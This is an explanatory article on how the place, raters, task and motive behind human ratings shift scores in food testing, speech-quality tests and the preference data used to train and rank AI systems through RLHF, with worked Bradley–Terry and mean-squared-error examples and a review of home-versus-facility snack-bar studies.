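# How the setting in which people give ratings changes the ratings used to train and evaluate AI

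## Rating settings and the use of human ratings in AI

Human ratings are judgements of quality that people give by marking a scale or choosing between alternatives. Food companies use them to choose between recipes, and telecommunications engineers use them to measure how good a call sounds. AI developers use them to train systems towards answers that people prefer and to rank finished systems. A rating depends on the item, which may be a food, a speech clip, a single AI answer or a whole AI system. It also depends on the setting, which consists of the place and equipment, the raters, the session, the task and the reason for rating.

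Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, and the chatbot writes a polite page about the duty to repair. A paid annotator, following written instructions, compares this letter with a second draft and prefers the first because it is complete and well organised. A visitor to a public comparison site, who enters the same request to compare two unnamed systems, sees the same letter beside a shorter one and votes for the shorter one. The tenant has already written politely twice and wanted a deadline and a threat, so gives the letter a thumbs-down.

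None of the three raters has made a mistake. The annotator has a duty to read closely but doesn't know about the earlier letters. The visitor can compare two answers but has no landlord to write to. The tenant knows exactly what the letter is for but could just as easily have given no rating. According to *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), users are the best judges of answers to their own requests, but a company has little means of checking how carefully they rate, whereas it can check its paid annotators. A developer therefore has to decide which of these ratings to collect, and needs to know how well each would predict the others.

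### Rating formats

Product testers mostly use the nine-point liking scale, which runs from "dislike extremely" (1) through "neither like nor dislike" (5) to "like extremely" (9). Researchers average the numbers over raters. The averages show how much people like each product as well as which one they like more, so a tester can see when people dislike both. Snyder, Bartoshuk and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale*, point out that the scale's designers meant it for comparing foods. Using it to compare groups of people can give misleading results, because "like extremely" may stand for a stronger feeling in one group than in another. The same caution applies whenever two settings draw different raters.

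The mean opinion score comes from telecommunications. Each rater grades a clip as excellent (5), good (4), fair (3), poor (2) or bad (1), and the score is the average. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, treats the score on its own as easy to misread. ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* distinguishes between scores for listening, talking and conversation, and between people's ratings and a model's estimates of them. ITU (2016) specifies the minimum information that should accompany any such score. An average also hides disagreement, one of the limitations that *QoE Beyond the MOS* (2016) discusses. A clip that every rater grades 3 gets the same score as a clip that half the raters grade 1 and half grade 5.

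AI developers rely heavily on pairwise preferences, in which a rater picks the better of two items. Some versions add a "no preference" option or ask how strong the preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, raters had five options, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

A preference between two options does not show how good either one is. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Acceptance and Preference Testing with Consumers* (2026) distinguishes liking from preference, because someone may choose one product over another while liking both or neither, and the two measures do not always rank products in the same order. ITU (2003) similarly warns that, for sound quality, comparing two sounds directly is not, in general, equivalent to grading each separately and taking the difference. Raters can also choose only from the options they are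 given. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. If every candidate answer is secular, no number of comparisons will reveal that some people wanted an answer that drew on their faith.

Feedback buttons typically collect something cruder, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer.

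### How ratings train and rank AI systems

Developers use human preferences to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow requests. They then collect pairwise preferences and train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

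For the second step, each record holds a prompt, the answer that the rater chose and the answer that the rater rejected. The reward model takes the prompt together with one answer and outputs a single number, the reward r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices that dates from 1952, converts two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

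If responses A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 50 per cent; if A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the average of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the rater made. When A leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. When many people rate the same pair, the best-fitting gap between the rewards is the one for which the predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose A. If 60 per cent chose A, A's reward minus B's is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41; if 40 per cent did, it is −0.41.

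The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change its predictions. A setting that makes raters equally more generous to both answers therefore has no effect on the reward model, but one that raises some answers more than others (an item-by-setting interaction) changes what the model learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly interprets the reward as representing whatever aspects of an answer the annotator was using on the sampled items, not quality in general.

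In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and a coefficient β sets its weight.

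This step can magnify a small difference between settings enough to reverse which answer a system learns to give. At the exact optimum, the odds of A against B equal the odds in the reference model multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). With β at 0.1, the 60 per cent majority multiplies the odds of A by about 58. If only 40 per cent of raters chose A in another setting, training would divide the odds by about 58 instead. Actual training stops short of the optimum, and a reward model never reproduces the votes exactly, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than a typical outcome.

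Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model on the preference pairs themselves. This method uses the same votes, so the setting still affects the result. Developers can also keep collecting preferences during training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this online RLHF, while offline RLHF uses a fixed dataset. Other AI systems and automatic checkers also supply many of the labels. Lambert describes RLHF today as one part of a longer sequence of training stages, which includes a separate form of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers. RLHF mostly contributes style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify.

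An evaluator can rank finished systems by averaging the scores of each system's answers, or by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula with one strength per system instead of one reward per answer. The French government's public comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), uses the second method. A visitor enters any prompt and reads two answers without knowing which systems wrote them. The visitor can continue the conversation, and can then vote or react to individual messages. The site reveals the systems' names only after that. The weekly ranking combines the votes and the reactions. The site's developers call the positions indicative, because the mix of prompts, the population of users and their self-selection all influence the result.

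### The five components of a setting

Settings differ in many details, but five components cover the ones that matter for comparing them.

Product testers usually use "setting" to mean place and equipment. *Consumer & Qualitative Research Approaches*, a glossary from the testing-software vendor Compusense, defines a central location test as one held in a controlled facility and a home-use test as one in which participants use the product under natural conditions at home. The Society of Sensory Professionals' *Sensory Data Publications* lists booths, partitioned areas and classrooms as settings within a facility. For rating AI answers, the equipment is a screen and an interface, and a phone shows less of two long answers at once than a desktop monitor does.

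The content of the session is a separate matter, and includes the number of items, their order, the time the rater spends on each, the instructions, and any information the tester reveals or withholds, such as the brand. Testers distinguish a monadic design, in which each person evaluates one product, from a sequential monadic design, in which each person evaluates several in turn.

Then there are the raters and their motives. A crowd worker rates for pay, a visitor to a comparison site perhaps from curiosity, and an annoyed customer to complain. Motive affects care, and care is hard to infer from votes alone. Cai and Li model it with an attentiveness level η between 0 (coin-tossing) and 1 (a perfect annotator):

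P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the share of the whole population that would prefer A. If a user picks system A's answers 60 per cent of the time, the user could be fully attentive and p could be 0.6. Alternatively, the user could be attentive only 20 per cent of the time (η = 0.2) and choose at random otherwise, while everyone who read the answers properly would prefer A. Telling these two cases apart requires information beyond the votes.

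The fourth component is whose task the rater is judging. The tenant judges a letter they need themselves. The annotator is a third-party rater, someone who rates an output that another person requested, and has to guess what that person wanted.

Last, people may give ratings because someone asks them to or because they choose to. Asking brings in ratings from people with no strong opinion, who might not bother to press an optional rating button.

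The table places five common settings against these components. The entries describe the usual case.

| Setting | Place and equipment | What the session contains | Who rates, and why | Whose task | Requested or volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central location test | Test facility; the tester prepares and serves the product | Fixed procedure, often several products in a planned order | Recruited consumers, usually for pay | The tester's | Requested |
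| Home-use test | The rater's home and own equipment | One or a few products, over days, largely in the rater's own way | Recruited consumers, usually for pay | Partly the rater's own: the tester picks the product, the rater decides how to use it | Requested |
| Crowdsourcing platform | Anywhere; the worker's own device | Short tasks in batches, with instructions and often check questions | Remote workers, for pay | Usually someone else's | Requested |
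| Public comparison site | Anywhere; the visitor's own device | One conversation with two unnamed systems, as long as the visitor likes | Visitors, mostly unpaid, from curiosity or for free access | The visitor's own prompt, though often only a trial | Volunteered, at the site's invitation |
| Feedback button in a product | Wherever the user is working; the user's own device | Ordinary use, usually one answer at a time | Users, to complain, to approve or to improve the product | The user's own | Volunteered |

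The main reason for separating the components is that they can vary independently. An in-home controlled test keeps the fixed procedure of a central location test but takes place in the rater's home. ChatGPT's comparison mode, Cai and Li's example, occasionally shows a user two answers to the same query and asks for a choice, so the task is the user's own but the rating is requested. The French site is also a mixed case. Termignon and colleagues take the absence of pay, badges and rankings as a sign that the votes reflect spontaneous engagement, but the site is widely used in schools and universities, where pupils may vote because a teacher has set the exercise.

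### What product testing can contribute

Product testers and AI developers both have ratings from one setting and want to predict ratings in another, the target setting, which is usually ordinary use. According to an earlier edition of the ASTM guide, a test's external validity (how far its results generalise) depends on the sample of respondents and how the researcher constructs the test. The guide also says that results will vary with the number and type of respondents, the size of the difference between the products and the test method. All these conditions apply to AI annotation.

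The analogy with food testing weakens because, in AI, the item being rated changes along with the setting. A manufacturer can send biscuits from one batch to both a test facility and people's homes, which changes only the setting. (Even this separation is imperfect for some foods, since someone testing a sauce at home decides what to serve with it.) AI users write their own requests, so when a developer moves from an annotation platform to a feedback button, both the prompts and the answers change. Longer conversations differ even more, because each reply depends on what the user wrote before it.

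The mix of prompts on a rating site can reverse the ranking of two systems, even when raters' opinions of each answer stay the same. Suppose system A wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with system B on programming questions and 40 per cent on letters, whoever the raters are. A would win 64 per cent of the votes on a site where 80 per cent of the prompts concern programming and the rest concern letters, but only 46 per cent on a site where 80 per cent concern letters and the rest programming.

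A developer can keep the items the same by showing paid annotators the users' requests and the original answers. This removes the difference in prompts, but the two groups still differ because the users were rating answers to their own requests and the annotators are not. In speech and image tests, laboratory and crowd raters can be given the same file, and in most such tests no one in either group had asked for it.

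Effect sizes from food studies cannot be applied to AI. Half a point on a nine-point liking scale has no fixed equivalent in votes between two answers, and some plausible causes of that shift, such as appetite or the rest of the meal, have no counterpart when someone reads a letter written by a chatbot. Product testing can suggest which components of the setting to vary and how to design the comparison, but how much each one matters for AI feedback has to be estimated from ratings of AI outputs.

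## Four ways a setting can change ratings

Researchers who study picture and sound quality often write a rating as a sum. *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019), a survey of such formulas, traces one version to 2014: a score equals the item's true quality, plus a constant bias for the rater, plus random error. Two more terms bring in the setting:

y = θ(item) + α(setting) + γ(item, setting) + b(rater) + error

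Here y is one score from one rater, and θ is the average score the item would get from a very large number of raters in the target setting. Another setting shifts scores by α on average and shifts each item's score by a further γ, which averages zero over the items in that setting. The term b is how generous or severe a rater usually is compared with others in the same setting, and the error covers whatever would make that rater give the item a different score next time. In the target setting, α and γ are zero by definition.

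Suppose tenants would give the polite letter about the boiler an average of 2.9 out of 5. Annotators score all letters 0.4 higher than tenants do (α), and polite letters 0.7 higher still (γ), so their average for this letter is 4.0. An annotator who usually scores half a point below colleagues (b = −0.5) would average 3.5 and might enter 3 or 4 on any one occasion.

Some measurement traditions leave γ out on purpose. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch models, a family of models from psychological and educational testing, to AI evaluation. The models put the objects, the questions and the raters on a single additive scale. When the data fit badly, Rasch practitioners look for a problem with the questions, the raters or the concept rather than adjust the model. But people comparing settings want to know how large the interaction is, so their model needs a separate term for it.

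### The four effects

The table gives invented average scores for three items in a target setting and in four other settings that each differ from the target in one way.

| Setting | Item A | Item B | Item C | Standard deviation of single ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Shifted | 4.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Compressed | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Noisier | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
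| Reordered | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

The shift is an α of 0.3. Compression halves each item's distance from the overall average of 3.6, which makes the γ terms −0.4, −0.2 and 0.6. When a setting stretches or compresses the scale, γ is proportional to the item's distance from the average, and the items keep their order. Noise comes from a wider spread of b and of the error. In the last row, γ is −0.3 for A and 0.3 for B. These values are unrelated to quality, and they put B ahead of A.

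Food scientists recognise similar patterns in individual tasters. *Application of Rasch Analysis in Sensory Difference Testing* (Ariakpomu, 2025) lists four kinds: those who score everything high or low, those who keep to a narrow part of the scale, those who overuse its ends, and those who rate the same sample inconsistently. A setting produces the same effects when it affects most of its raters in the same way. In *Subjective Quality Assessment of Compressed Tone-Mapped High Dynamic Range Videos* (2024), scores from two rating protocols correlated at 0.85, but one group of raters spread their scores more widely, rating poor videos lower and good videos higher than the other group did.

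A straight line fitted from one setting's scores to the other's can correct a shift or a stretch, but not noise or reordering. *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (2022) explains that this "first-order mapping" removes differences in bias and gradient without changing the rank order. In *Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing*, Naderi, Möller and Cutler (2021) ran one speech test three times with different crowd workers and found that the third run was offset from the others. The mapping reduced the typical disagreement between runs from 0.175 to 0.125 points. In *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity* (2020), however, a mapping between crowd and laboratory scores significantly reduced the error for only one of the datasets.

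The additive model is only an approximation near the ends of a scale. If a setting raised every score by 0.8, item A would get 5.2 out of 5, which is impossible. Ratings of the best items instead cluster at the top of the scale, so a setting that raises ratings can also shrink the differences among those items.

### What cancels when two items are compared

Suppose n raters score item i and n raters score item j, all in the same setting. The difference between the averages is

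(θi − θj) + (γi − γj) + averaged rater and error terms

Both averages contain the same α, so it cancels when they are compared. If the same people rate both items, their b terms cancel too. The averaged terms shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of raters, n, grows. The γ terms depend only on the item and the setting, so they stay the same size however many people rate. The setting reverses the order of the items whenever γj − γi is larger than θi − θj. This happens in the last row of the table, where γj − γi is 0.6 and θi − θj is 0.4.

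The shift matters again when a company requires a minimum score, say 4.0 for a launch, or compares one product's laboratory score with another's score from home. Educational testers make the same distinction in generalizability theory, which they use to divide the variation in scores among its sources. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, explain that the error in ranking students comes from interactions between students and the conditions of the test. The error in students' absolute marks also includes the effects of the conditions themselves, as when an exam is hard for everyone.

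Interactions, where a change of setting alters the ranking of what is rated, can add more error than shifts that affect all the scores equally. *Increasing dependability of caregiver implementation fidelity estimates in early intervention* analysed scores for how faithfully 20 caregivers carried out a programme, across two occasions, two routines and two raters. Differences between occasions that affected everyone made up 12.2 per cent of the error variance, while changes in the caregivers' ranking from one occasion to the other made up 42.2 per cent. About 92 per cent of the error variance came from sources unrelated to the raters, so adding raters would have improved the scores very little, and observing the caregivers on more occasions would have helped much more.

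### The same effects in pairwise preferences

For a choice between two items in one setting, the model becomes

P(i beats j) = logistic((θi − θj + γi − γj)/τ)

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models, with two additions: the γ terms and τ, which grows with noise. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the usual derivation. A rater adds a random amount to the value of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail) of scale τ, the probability of each choice is exactly logistic. One person judges both answers in one setting, so α and b cancel before the vote.

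When i leads by 1 and the γ terms are zero, i wins 73 per cent of votes if τ is 1 and 62 per cent if τ is 2. Doubling every gap between items has the same effect on the votes as halving τ. Votes alone therefore cannot show whether the gaps are wider or the raters are less noisy. The only changes visible in pairwise data are win rates moving towards or away from 50 per cent and items changing rank.

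Careless answers pull win rates towards 50 per cent, as Cai and Li's attentiveness formula implies. If a fifth of raters answer at random (η = 0.8), a true win rate of 70 per cent becomes 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50, or 66 per cent. Careless answering differs slightly from a larger τ because it also caps the win rate, here at 90 per cent. It lowers a true win rate of 95 per cent to 86 per cent, while an increase in τ large enough to lower 70 to 66 would lower 95 only to 91.

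Unlike random answering, γ can push a true majority below 50 per cent. With τ at 1, the formula would give item A in the table 60 per cent of votes against item B in the target setting, but 45 per cent in the reordered one. Collecting more votes in the reordered setting would only estimate the 45 per cent more precisely.

### What a reward model learns from each effect

A shift raises or lowers all the scores in a setting by the same amount, so it cancels out when a rater chooses between two answers. It affects a reward model only if the developer builds pairs from separate scores and mixes settings. An answer that scored 3.8 from generous raters in one setting then appears better than an answer that scored 3.6 from severe raters in another, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to whatever kind of answer was rated in the generous setting.

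Compression and noise make the reward gaps smaller. The best-fitting gap is 0.85 at a win rate of 70 per cent and 0.66 at 66 per cent. If every gap shrinks by the same factor, the developer can undo the effect on the finished system by reducing the penalty coefficient β by that factor, because the optimum depends only on the ratio of reward to penalty. Careless answering shrinks large gaps by a greater factor than small ones, so a single change to β corrects for it only roughly.

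Reward models tolerate a good deal of random error in their training labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, took four public preference datasets, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of records, and trained reward models of several sizes. They report that accuracy held up until they had swapped 30 to 40 per cent of the labels, though at 30 per cent the models had already lost between 5 and 21 per cent of their best accuracy. The predicted win probabilities moved towards 50 per cent but mostly stayed on the correct side of it. Swapping 30 per cent of labels has the same effect on win rates as having 60 per cent of raters answer at random, since a random answer is right half the time.

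*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) suggests that noisy labels increase the number of comparisons needed, because the noise has to average out. When simulated noise changed 33.6 per cent of 300,000 labels, performance still followed the theoretical trend, but less closely. Swapping labels uniformly may also understate the effect of noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, which it considers more realistic. Such mistakes affect the pairs a developer needs to tell good answers from slightly better ones.

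The γ terms become part of the reward. If annotators favour polite letters and tenants do not, the reward model learns to reward politeness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a case in which strain during annotation changes what raters prefer. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points, that kind of answer's overall win rate rises from 50 to 53 per cent. The fitted reward gap rises by 0.12. With β at 0.1, exact optimisation then multiplies the odds of that kind of answer by 3.3. In the paper, the strain effect is a hypothesis and the numbers are illustrations. The same arithmetic applies to any other cause that moves preferences in a consistent direction.

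### Trading bias against noise

A developer often has to choose between a few ratings from a setting close to the target and many cheap ratings from a setting further away. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value, puts bias and noise in the same units. For the difference between two items, each rated by n separate people, it is

(γi − γj)² + 2σ²/n

where σ is the standard deviation of single ratings. The 2 is there because both averages contribute noise.

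In an invented example, a laboratory and a crowd each estimate the difference between two items' ratings in the target setting. The laboratory's estimate is unbiased and its ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, so with 25 raters per item its mean squared error is 2 × 1.0²/25, or 0.08. The crowd's estimate has a bias of 0.2 and its ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, so with n raters per item its mean squared error is 0.2² + 2 × 1.5²/n, or 0.04 + 4.5/n. The crowd needs 113 raters per item to match the laboratory, but would need only 57 without the bias.

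| Laboratory raters per item | Mean squared error | Crowd raters per item needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 29 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 113 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 450 |
| 50 | 0.04 | None: the crowd approaches 0.04 but never reaches it |
| More than 50 | Below 0.04 | None |

If a crowd rating costs a fifth as much as a laboratory rating, it is cheaper to use the crowd to match the precision of 25 laboratory raters, but not of 40. Cheap, slightly biased ratings suit rough screening, but they lose their cost advantage as the required precision rises.

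Two settings with equal mean squared error can still lead to decisions of different quality. Suppose item i is better by 0.1 and the crowd's bias favours j. With 25 laboratory raters per item, the better item gets the higher average rating about 64 per cent of the time. With 113 crowd raters per item, the worse item gets the higher average about 69 per cent of the time, and with 2,000 this rises to about 98 per cent. If the bias favoured i instead, the crowd would do better than the laboratory, but a developer who has only the crowd's ratings cannot tell which item the bias favours.

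These counts also assume that raters err independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work under shared conditions in groups of 200, and judgements within a group correlate at only 0.1, their ratings provide as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference annotators, so the real loss could be much smaller or larger.

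### Why a high correlation can hide reversals

Scores from two settings can correlate highly even when the settings disagree about which item is best. Suppose five items score 1, 2, 3, 4.4 and 4.5 in one setting, and 1, 2, 3, 4.5 and 4.4 in the other. The correlation is 0.999, but the top two items have swapped places. Pearson's correlation, the usual measure, also stays the same if every score in one setting is raised by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. Researchers still often report that two settings agree because their scores correlate highly, as crowd and laboratory scores for speech frequently do.

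More generally, let s be the standard deviation of quality among the items and g the standard deviation of the γ terms. If γ is unrelated to quality, and both settings have unlimited raters, the correlation between them is

s / √(s² + g²)

With g at 0.3, a varied set of items (s = 1.0) gives a correlation of 0.96, while a shortlist of similar items (s = 0.2) gives 0.55, even though the settings differ by the same amount in both cases. If the γ terms follow a normal distribution, two items one point apart swap places about 1 per cent of the time, and two items 0.1 apart swap about 41 per cent of the time. Developers usually care about the close pairs, because they rarely need a study to reject a very bad system.

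Studies that compare automatic scores of text with human ones have run into the same problem. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that a few unusually good or bad translation systems could produce a high correlation regardless of how the scores related for the other systems. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), correlations on two datasets fell as the comparison narrowed to the top systems, and some became negative, although a few measures did better on another dataset. *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (2023) found that automatic measures correlated with each other much more strongly across all chatbots than among the top scorers.

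Rank correlations also hide reversals. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that Kendall's coefficient, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, includes pairs with an obvious winner. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − coefficient)/2. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of AI judges, reports a coefficient of 0.64 between two judges' rankings of ten models, so the judges ordered about 8 of the 45 pairs differently. These disagreements clustered in the middle of the ranking, where noise was large compared with the gaps between models. Gaps at the top can also be tiny. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) showed that removing 2 of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, changed which model came first.

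Naderi and colleagues compared laboratory scores for single speech clips with crowd scores from listeners who judged each processed clip against the original. The correlation was 0.86 across 48 kinds of degradation. But speech with a fifth of its data packets missing came last in the laboratory and 22nd in the comparison test. Crowd workers who rated single clips agreed closely with the laboratory, so the difference probably came from the rating method and had little to do with where people listened. Naderi and colleagues suggest that listeners who had heard the original minded the gaps less because they already knew the words.

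A low correlation is equally hard to interpret, because noise reduces it. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes that even a measure that predicted true human opinion perfectly would correlate imperfectly with a finite set of ratings. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, give the best correlation that such a perfect predictor can expect:

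√(s² / (s² + σ²/n))

The expected correlation between two identical settings is the square of this, since both contain noise. With σ at 1.0 and 25 raters per item, the expected correlation is 0.96 for the varied items and only 0.50 for the shortlist. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected choices between code suggestions inside programmers' own editors. Its ranking of ten models had a rank correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with Chatbot Arena's general ranking. Some of the disagreement may reflect the different tasks, as Chi and colleagues argue, and some may be noise. To separate reordering from noise, researchers need a bridging sample, a set of items rated in both settings, with enough raters to estimate the noise in each.

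### Bias depends on the target setting

Pieper and Voran's calculations assume that the average vote converges on an item's true quality as votes accumulate. Individual biases don't violate this assumption if they average zero, because they then only make the votes more variable. If they average something else, that amount stays in the mean opinion score however many people vote. True quality can't be observed, so no one can tell from ratings in a single setting whether the assumption holds.

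In generalizability theory, the investigator deals with this by stating which conditions the scores should generalise to. Tavakol and Brennan call these conditions the universe of generalization. A student's "universe score", which replaces the true score, is the student's average over all the test forms in that universe. For ratings of products and AI outputs, the target setting plays the role of the universe. Calling a laboratory unbiased therefore means that its γ terms are zero relative to a named target setting.

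Naderi and colleagues repeated an ITU laboratory speech experiment from the early 1990s with crowd workers, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.17. The laboratory listeners had hardly marked down speech with background noise. Naderi and colleagues suspect that these listeners used one ear, sat in a noisy room, and expected only the sound quality of a telephone call at the time. They conclude that the laboratory scores should no longer count as ground truth. That is reasonable for predicting how today's listeners would rate the clips, but someone studying what satisfied telephone users in 1990 might still prefer the laboratory scores.

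The choice of target also changes the results in the invented example of the laboratory and the crowd. If the developer wants to predict ratings given under the crowd's conditions, the crowd is unbiased and the laboratory has the bias of 0.2. The mean squared error with 25 laboratory raters per item then rises from 0.08 to 0.12, and the crowd needs 38 raters per item instead of 113 to match the laboratory.

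## Products rated at home and in a test facility

Most foods and household goods are meant for use at home, but manufacturers often test them in a facility. Researchers have compared the two settings since the 1950s without agreeing on whether people give different scores. *On the validity of longitudinal comparisons of central location consumer testing results* (Shi, Stelick and colleagues, 2021) cites studies that found a difference, studies that found none, and studies where the result depended on the product. In the paper's own experiment, the same people rated the same products in both places, following almost the same procedure.

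### The same snack bars in two places

Seventy-nine people rated a chocolate, a cinnamon and a honey bar both at Cornell University's sensory centre and at home, at least a week apart. About half started at home. The bars came unbranded in coded containers, and participants didn't know that both sessions used the same ones. At home, they opened a bag of samples they had collected, followed the facility's instructions and answered the same questions on their own devices instead of the facility's iPads.

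Location had no significant effect on nine-point liking ratings averaged across the three products (p = 0.663), but its effect differed by product (p = 0.040). The chocolate bar scored 0.456 points higher at home than in the test facility (p = 0.024), while ratings of the other two products did not differ significantly between settings.

A rough calculation from the p-values suggests that scores across all three bars averaged only about 0.05 points higher at home, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.3. The honey and cinnamon bars must therefore have scored about 0.15 points lower at home, on average, so the chocolate bar's score rose by about 0.6 points relative to theirs. Shi and colleagues conclude that people like products slightly more when they test them at home, but in their data this is true of one bar out of three.

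The evidence for the interaction is also fairly weak. Participants rated appearance, flavour, texture and overall liking, and only overall liking showed a significant interaction. In 2018, 102 people had rated the same bars at the same facility. The chocolate bar's average score differed by 0.41 points between the two years (p = 0.059), almost as much as between the facility and the home.

The faults that people marked differed more clearly between the two settings. Participants said whether attributes such as sweetness were too weak, too strong or about right. In penalty analysis, researchers use these answers to calculate how much lower a product scores among people who find fault with an attribute than among those who think it about right. The same bars had far more penalties in the facility than at home. Shi and colleagues infer that a facility is better for diagnosing what is wrong with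 a product, but they leave open which setting better measures how much people like it.

### An average of 28 comparisons

Shi and colleagues also did a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons from six earlier articles. Each compared a food's liking scores at home and in a facility, and home scores were 0.41 points higher on average. This difference is outside the range that their own experiment supports for the average of the three bars. One possible reason is that the meta-analysis excluded modified home tests, whereas the snack bar participants had to follow the facility's procedure at home.

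The 28 comparisons provide less evidence than 28 independent ones would. Foods from one article usually share a laboratory, a procedure and often the same participants, but the analysis entered each food separately. If results from the same article correlated at 0.5 (an assumed figure), 28 comparisons spread evenly over six articles would be equivalent to about 10 independent ones. The confidence interval around 0.41 would then need to be about 1.7 times as wide as one calculated as if all 28 were independent.

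The mix of rating scales matters less. Boutrolle and colleagues (2007) used a ten-point scale, and the other articles used nine-point scales. A difference of 0.41 on a ten-point scale covers the same share of the scale as 0.36 on a nine-point one, so converting those comparisons would barely change the average. Standardised differences, which don't depend on the length of the scale, also showed higher ratings at home.

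A bigger problem with using the average is that location affects some products more than others. Suppose a company subtracts 0.41 from home scores to compare them with old facility scores. In the snack bar experiment, the chocolate bar's adjusted score would have been within 0.05 points of its facility score, but the other two bars' scores would have been more than half a point too low. Boutrolle and colleagues also found that results differed between types of product.

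### Following the facility's procedure at home

Home tests range from close copies of a facility test to tests that share almost none of its conditions. Dinnella, Pierguidi and colleagues (2021), in *Remote testing*, describe a strict version, which they distinguish from a home-use test. Each participant receives a box of coded samples, crackers for clearing the palate and a white paper towel to cover the table. They must sit alone in a quiet room and avoid cooking for an hour beforehand. A supervisor watches up to six people at once on a video call, checks that they have lined up the samples in the right order, and messages anyone who departs from the procedure. *Impacts of Utensil Conditions on Consumer Perception and Acceptance of Food Samples* calls a similar arrangement with uniform utensils an "in-home booth".

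An ordinary home-use test is much less controlled. *Comparison of Home Use Tests with Differing Time and Order Controls* (Lee and Lee, 2021) found that people testing snacks at home preferred to eat them in the evening, whereas facilities typically hold sessions between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Participants made more errors when they had more rules about time and order to follow, although the researchers could correct most of the errors afterwards.

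Ratings given at home were no noisier than ratings given in test facilities in an analysis by the European Sensory Network, an association of research organisations. The analysis used 245 data sets from the network's members, covering food, personal care and household products in 19 countries. Hasted, McEwan and Jenner wrote the analysis, according to the network's *New publication in FQP* (2022). When participants followed the facility's procedure at home, noise was 9 per cent lower on average than in the facility, according to the network's *Makes people feel more at ease*.

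The saving in participants would be modest. For the same precision, a tester could recruit 9 per cent fewer people if the variance were 9 per cent lower, or 17 per cent fewer if the standard deviation were 9 per cent lower. Differences between the products or participants in the two groups of data sets might also explain some of the reduction. In both places noise rose with the number of products in a test, and a test of 16 products needed more than 400 participants to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting differences at the 5 per cent level. People also usually gave the first sample a higher liking score, which biases comparisons between home and facility if the two sessions contain different numbers of products.

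Most experiments that use the same procedure in both places have found that location has little effect. Cheung, Kramer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Individual Differences in Sweet Taste Hedonics*, measured the sugar concentration that 21 adults liked best in water and in vanilla milk. Each person had two sessions in the laboratory and two at home with an experimenter on a video call. The best-liked concentration was nearly the same in both places. This measure would not have detected a general shift in liking scores.

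The study also found the same individual differences at home and in the laboratory. People's best-liked concentrations in one session correlated at about 0.71 with those in another. If place made no difference, the average of two home sessions should correlate at about 0.83 with the average of two laboratory sessions. The actual correlations were 0.84 to 0.87, so people's preferences were no less consistent between home and laboratory than they would have been between sessions in the same room. With only 21 people, though, the study could have missed a small effect.

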